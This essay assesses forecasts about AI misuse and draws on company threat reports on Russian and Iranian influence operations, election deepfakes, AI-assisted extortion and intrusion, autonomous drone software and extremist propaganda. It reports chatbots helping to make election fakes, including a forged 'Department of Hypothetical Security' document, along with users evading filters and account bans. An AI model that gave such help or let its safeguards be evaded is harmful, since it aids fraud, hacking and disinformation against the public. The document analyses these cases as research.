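The Russian operators ran a fake think tank called the Social Research Center, under an invented leader named Mia Clark. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names the campaign "Dark Clark" after her. The centre hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These hires wrote most of its material. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their bosses.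 Fake material was a minority of the work, but some of it spread. In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied.

The stunt that spread furthest was a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry. The hoax relied mainly on an official-sounding name and an existing grievance, both of which propagandists had long before GPT-2.

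Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

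That contrast is the clearest evidence on the bottleneck, because the operators and the model were the same and the main difference was the route to readers. It isn't a controlled comparison, since an article takes more work than a comment. Johnson also notes that many of the planted articles drew little reaction. But NPR reports a similar pattern across the campaigns as a whole, with those that placed stories in established outlets seeming to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI similarly found that Rybar's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of the accounts.

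Better prose can still help propagandists reach readers, but only where poor fluency was the obstacle, as it can be when an editor decides what to publish. Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher who also worked on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. A persona also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but that is weaker evidence because the posts appeared in a community section that staff do not review beforehand.

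The ratings of 4 and 5 measure how far a story spread and who responded to it, not how many people believed it. An official denial may reach more people than the original lie. OpenAI also learned of many of the successes from the operators' own reports to their superiors, and when it checked them, it found that the Russians had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Language models have so far made propaganda text cheap to produce, as forecast, but influencing people is still not cheap. OpenAI said that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI easing some of the work, and the most successful of them still hired staff. The forecast of more automation has proved partly right, since DCWeekly automated much of its rewriting while Dark Clark relied on people. Machine-written falsehood has clearly increased from almost nothing.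 Nobody can yet test whether disinformation as a whole has grown, because there is no full count from before or after language models came into use.

### Elections

Many people expected cheap disinformation to do the most damage in elections. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted more than 20 attempts to use its models to create fake content aimed at elections around the world, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*. Yet R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* concludes that the effects that year fell far short of the fears.

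The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that period. About half had no deceptive purpose, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, likewise argues that the alarm about generative AI and elections went beyond the evidence. It reasons that people who want false stories about the other side already have more than they can read, so new ones mostly compete with the existing ones.

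One reply is that important uses may stay hidden for a while. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) recalls that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to have little interest in data, and that its work with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data, became clear only afterwards. It would therefore be premature to declare 2026 harmless within weeks of the vote. But a late disclosure that a campaign had used a technique would not by itself show that the technique had changed votes.

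American campaigns had adopted the technology by the November 2026 midterms, when they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The comparison implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple partly reflects a tiny starting point. AI-generated ads are also not necessarily false, and campaigns that pay to promote them avoid the distribution problem that defeats most covert operators.

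Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, the Texas Democrat who was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race. The title of Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives the obvious interpretation. The results are consistent with that interpretation but are weak evidence for it, because a candidate can lose votes to a deepfake and still win. Parties also lose midterms for many reasons, and the ads could have narrowed some defeats. Measuring their effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

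AI chatbots could also mislead voters. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing. Larry Norden, the center's vice president for elections, discussed the resulting brief in Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). He was surprised that every chatbot disputed every theory, though a third of the responses contained a factual error.

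The same chatbots were much worse at refusing to help with fakes. All of them gave advice on making deceptive content convincing. Most refused to write a hundred prompts for fake election images, but xAI's Grok wrote them, and every image tool the testers then tried produced at least some deceptive material. ChatGPT once refused to forge a document from the Department of Homeland Security but offered one from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", and a faster version of ChatGPT then changed the name back. Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made images, even ones they had produced. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that significant flaws remained in follow-up tests in October.

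The Brennan Center tested what the tools would do, but not whether anyone saw the results or changed their vote. Exposure through chatbots was probably modest in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. It also cites an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, in which most chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate (92 to 95%), though accuracy was lower in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8% would matter much more if most voters asked chatbots how to vote.

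### Trust

In 2023 Kreps and Doug Kriner, another Cornell political scientist, accepted that false stories would not necessarily change minds, since political views are entrenched. They still thought fluent, targeted text could make foreign campaigns more effective than Russia's in 2016, but they put more weight on distrust. If fake text, images and video are everywhere, people may stop believing anything, or believe only their own party. Kreps and McCain had raised that possibility in 2019, but it had since become a central part of Kreps's argument.

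Kreps and Kriner were also concerned about officials' trust in the public. A legislator who can't tell real letters from machine-written ones may misjudge what voters want. They had tested this in 2020. They wrote advocacy letters on six issues, trained GPT-3 on them and had it write hundreds more, some left-wing and some right-wing. They sent over 32,000 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, who replied to 15.4% of the machine-written emails and 17.3% of the human-written ones. On three of the six issues, the reply rates were statistically indistinguishable.

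A gap of 1.9 percentage points means the machine-written letters got about 11% fewer replies. That would matter little to someone who can generate thousands of letters for almost nothing. In 2017 bots sent the Federal Communications Commission more than eight million comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was obvious because over 90% of the comments were not unique. A language model can word every comment differently, which would defeat one of the easier ways to catch a fake campaign.

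A reply is weak evidence that an office believed a constituent wrote the letter, though. The office might send a standard answer to almost any polite letter, or answer a suspicious one to avoid insulting a real constituent. About five in six emails got no reply, whether a person or GPT-3 wrote them. The experiment did not measure whether the letters changed legislators' votes or their views of public opinion. Some legislators said afterwards that they could spot machine-written letters because they knew how their constituents write. If so, they may have recognized GPT-3's letters more often than the reply rates suggest. Newer models can imitate a local style much better.

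The experiment also can't show that trust fell, because people have no reason to become suspicious of fakes they don't detect. Evidence for the broader forecast about public trust is thin. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) asserts that generative AI is creating a crisis of authenticity and trust, but doesn't measure it. Bode and Groome report that election officials worry about AI-generated content undermining confidence in elections. The officials may be right, but their worry doesn't show that public confidence has fallen. The experiment by Tulin and colleagues comes closer, but the damage came from educational videos about AI rather than from AI content itself.

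Americans' trust in government, like their trust in the media, was already falling before ChatGPT. In the interview with Hendrix, Norden says many election officials no longer trust the federal government, which he blames on false claims from the administration and the removal of people those officials used to work with. He adds that many of the chatbots' broken links led to government pages the administration had taken down.

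Researchers could isolate the effect of AI by randomly assigning people to see more or less synthetic content for several months and then measuring their trust in real news. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that a study of roughly that length is feasible, though theirs measured policy views. The forecast that synthetic text would cause a general loss of trust across society is not yet testable, because no country has kept its internet free of machine-written text and could serve as a comparison group.

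## Whether armed groups, criminals and other nonstate actors took up AI

Most of the propagandists discussed so far worked for governments. In her Brookings report *Democratizing Harm*, Kreps (2021) considered people who don't. She compared AI with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of money, rare materials and specialised scientists, and governments that have such weapons guard the technology closely. AI is cheaper. Companies and universities develop most of it for civilian use and publish some of it for anyone to adapt. Kreps therefore expected AI to spread to groups without a state's resources. She thought these groups would find it especially useful because it could help them make up for what they lacked.

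She was right that nonstate actors would use AI, but less right about them building it. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from January 2026, Kyle Chan writes that American and Chinese labs develop and run the vast majority of the world's top models. Anyone can use those models for a few hundred dollars, but the handful of companies that run them can watch much of what nonstate actors do with AI, and sometimes stop it. Most of the evidence below comes from those companies, so it again misses what people do with privately run models.

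### Cybercrime

Kreps expected AI to help criminals find weak points in computer systems, extort money, and write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or data. Her main example of extortion was the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies on the American East Coast. She did not claim that the attackers had used AI.

By 2025 a criminal had used AI for almost every stage of a data extortion attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped decide which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the demands, and wrote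 the ransom notes.

A second case in the same report fits Kreps's argument better because the criminal had little skill of their own. This person sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have got the core parts working without Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes larger attacks. One French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, tracked 42 targets among European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist then combined the stolen records with older leaks and published a service where anyone could look up people affiliated with one political movement by name. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding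 payment, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Criminals have also begun to use AI to find new software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says Google stopped what may have been a mass attack based on a previously unreported flaw. Google believed AI had helped develop the attackers' working exploit, the first such case it had seen involving an unknown flaw. It inferred this from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. Attackers needed a valid password to use the flaw, so it was less dangerous than the phrase "mass exploitation" suggests.

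State hackers have gained from the same tools. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator who automated much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator's methods and targets matched Russian state espionage. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for their government. Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If so, AI has narrowed the gap in skill between an individual and an intelligence service. That doesn't mean individuals have gained an advantage over states, the larger change Kreps had in mind. The criminals' known victims were also mostly companies rather than governments.

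It is unclear how typical these attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. In *Beyond the Hype*, published in August 2026 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that AI is "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime". They think criminals usually change their methods when they lose an old source of income, not when a new technology arrives. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* does not necessarily contradict this, because a link to AI could be anything from an email corrected by AI to an attack that agents ran from start to finish.

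AI has helped criminals find weaknesses and extort money, as forecast. The broader claim that AI would shift the balance of power from states to nonstate groups cannot yet be tested in cyberspace, because nobody has comparable counts of what each could do before and after AI.

### Drones

Kreps called it "almost inevitable" that nonstate actors would make more use of drones and "AI-enabled autonomous capabilities". The two predictions should be judged separately, because a drone can be very effective with a person steering it.

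Piloted drones were already spreading among nonstate actors when Kreps wrote. She cited a study that found 440 attacks by nonstate actors using armed drones, 99% of them between August 2016 and March 2020 and all but seven in the Middle East and North Africa. In the Iraqi city of Mosul, Islamic State flew about 300 drone missions in one month, a third of them armed strikes, using small quadcopters that cost around $650. Cartels were using drones to carry drugs and to watch and kill rivals.

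Nonstate actors continued to use drones. On 7 October 2023 Hamas dropped explosives from small drones on Israeli observation posts, and from that November Yemen's Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea with larger ones. The forecast about drones was correct, though it was easy to make by 2021, and AI contributed little to the trend. Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, a 2022 follow-up to the report, concedes that drones were spreading and "did not need AI".

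Autonomy is harder to assess. Many drones can fly a programmed route by themselves, but Kreps worried about drones that also choose whom to attack. She imagined armed groups using them to assassinate individuals, kill members of an ethnic group or overwhelm air defences in swarms. Her closest example came from Libya in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone that can find and strike targets without a link to its operator. The UN investigators' report left it unclear whether the drone had ever fired in that mode. Kreps also acknowledged that these forces were not really a nonstate group.

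A more recent project had a more ambitious design but is not known to have been used. Anthropic found a team of Russians, probably freelancers, using Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. They claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic couldn't verify, so they may not have been nonstate actors.

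This case suggests that large language models can contribute to drone development. A drone that selects its own targets relies mainly on image recognition and navigation software, which doesn't need a chatbot to run, but Claude can now do much of an engineering team's work in writing it. Anthropic found a similar use in northern Yemen, where a cell used Claude to help develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic did not name the group behind the cell.

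None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which a nonstate group's drone chose its own target. In January 2026 Chan still described such attacks as something that improved technology "may" allow. Confirmation is difficult, as in the Libyan case, because the same drone can fly with or without a human in control, and investigators who arrive afterwards may be unable to tell which. The forecast about autonomous targeting therefore cannot be tested yet.

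### Propaganda by extremists and for hire

Kreps's example of disinformation by armed groups was militants in India who had spread fake videos and photos to incite violence. She expected language models and deepfakes to make such material more sophisticated, and imagined forged orders from military commanders that would confuse troops or turn the public against a war.

Extremists did start using AI. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that Islamic State supporters were circulating video bulletins read by AI-generated newsreaders. But most of the large operations that AI companies have described involved other people. None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report came from a jihadist group. Four served governments or state media: two Russian, one Iranian and one from the United Arab Emirates. Commercial firms ran two. The other three were the work of one person in Bangladesh,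 another in Kenya, and people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement.

The MEK is the closest of these to the groups Kreps wrote about, since it once fought an armed campaign against the Iranian government and the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation until 2012. Its supporters had an AI agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then hold live political conversations in his name with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI. These conversations were closer to the persuasive chatbots in the experiments than to a fake news story, although nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind.

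The operation in Bangladesh shows that a propagandist now needs few resources. One person in a rural district had Claude write at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting a party that had lost power. They were for videos aimed at villagers who read little. The operator's notes included the line "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no sign that they had spread beyond the accounts posting them.

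Kreps said little about private contractors, who turned out to be important. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which suggests it was selling a service rather than promoting a cause of its own. Few real people responded. A Turkish technology company built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts and voter data for all 222 constituencies.

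Some contractors work for states, which makes it hard to separate state from nonstate actors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the people behind the campaign against data centres probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The leaked GoLaxy documents are a similar case. According to Axios, they describe AI personas that can adapt to an audience or imitate real people, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services.

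In published cases, states have used AI-written text the most, followed by firms, some of which work for states. Terrorists are a distant third. This order could be misleading, because a security-conscious jihadist group would download a model rather than use an American company's chatbot. Even so, it shows that Kreps was looking at the wrong nonstate actors. Her forecast about disinformation was partly right. Individuals, firms and political movements now use AI to produce disinformation in bulk, but there is little evidence that terrorists have gained much from it.

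### What the 2021 report left out

Kreps wrote a year before ChatGPT and treated AI mainly as a component that makes a drone, a hacking tool or a propaganda campaign work better. She did not discuss a general-purpose assistant that anyone can ask for help with almost anything, which is how Claude was used in most of the cases above. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel there in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had provided only public information, along with warnings. The case is evidence that attackers consult chatbots, but it does not show that the soldier needed one.

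The report also missed fraud with cloned voices. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*, written after ChatGPT's launch, includes it, and the FBI has since begun to count AI-related fraud. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), victims filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025 and lost $893 million, about $40,000 per complaint. The scammers used fake profiles and fake identity documents as well as cloned voices.

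Most of the money went to investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI's confirmed share at $632 million, or about 7%, of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to such scams. The FBI warns that its figures may be too low, and victims who don't realise that a voice or photograph is fake can't report it as AI. But a scam reported as involving AI might have succeeded without it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for routine work such as translation and scripts.

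Kreps's early warnings also leave out sexual deepfakes. She discussed deepfakes of politicians and celebrities, whom she considered the usual targets because forgers needed large amounts of real footage. Newer tools need only a few photographs, so private people can become targets too. The later Brookings article warns that criminals may use sexual deepfakes for extortion.

The most serious omission may be biological weapons, which Chan singles out as a worrying use of AI by nonstate actors. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of researchers who used Claude for work that could support such weapons, including work on dangerous viruses. These were working scientists, several with state backing, and Anthropic does not say they intended harm. The cases show that people will evade access controls to get AI's help with risky biology, but they are not evidence of a terrorist plot.

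### Bans, flight limits and restricted models

Kreps opposed a general ban on AI because too many ordinary products depend on it. She also opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons, which twenty-eight governments had proposed. The United States and Russia were blocking any binding agreement, and she expected the most dangerous actors to ignore one anyway. And she thought autonomous weapons might spare civilians whom a tired or frightened soldier would kill. Her example was the AI-assisted machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh but not his wife, who was sitting beside him. But by her own account a person fired that gun remotely, so the example is weak evidence about fully autonomous weapons.

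Her point about enforcement is also incomplete, because a treaty can affect an armed group that hasn't signed it. Turkey supplied the drones used in Libya, and a treaty that bound Turkey could have limited what its allies there received. Kreps accepted a milder version of this argument when she wrote that shared norms could hinder exports from states to nonstate groups.

She preferred limits built into drones to stop them from flying into a military base or a leader's residence. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, already had such limits but later abandoned many of them. In January 2025 it announced that its American software would no longer block flights in restricted areas and would only warn pilots. DJI argued that the operator is ultimately responsible for a flight.

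It is not clear how much protection this removed. The old limits could stop a careless hobbyist, and perhaps an attacker who hadn't planned much. They did not stop drones built from parts or skilled users who altered the software. They also covered only fixed places such as airports, not moving targets such as a patrol or a convoy. Still, the largest manufacturer voluntarily moved in the opposite direction from the one Kreps recommended.

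In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the wider release of its Claude Mythos model because it feared misuse, according to a *Fortune* item quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. It first gave a preview version to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for similar reasons, but with much less evidence of danger. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

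In its 2026 report, Anthropic found almost no misuse of Mythos-class models or of Claude Fable, a related model released to the public in June with extra safeguards. The one exception was an attempt to train a rival model on their answers. That is encouraging, but the report only covers the period up to August, less than three months after Fable's release. Blocking dangerous requests has also had some effect. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the better ones blocked the work.

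Banning accounts has been less effective. The propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. The hacktivist who attacked European parties spent a month using access stolen from paying customers, so had no personal account to ban. The cell in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

Chan's proposals differ from Kreps's mainly in whom they would bind. Kreps doubted that international regulation could work, because terrorists and criminals would be outside it. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits for the companies that supply the models, share information about people who misuse them, and set up a crisis hotline. This avoids Kreps's objection, since the suppliers are few and known, but it requires two rivals to cooperate and would not recall models that people have already downloaded. Chan wants the limits to be common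 because he expects users refused by one company to go to a less restrictive one. Anthropic found a service that did this automatically for virologists in countries where Claude is not available, sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator, who returned within days.
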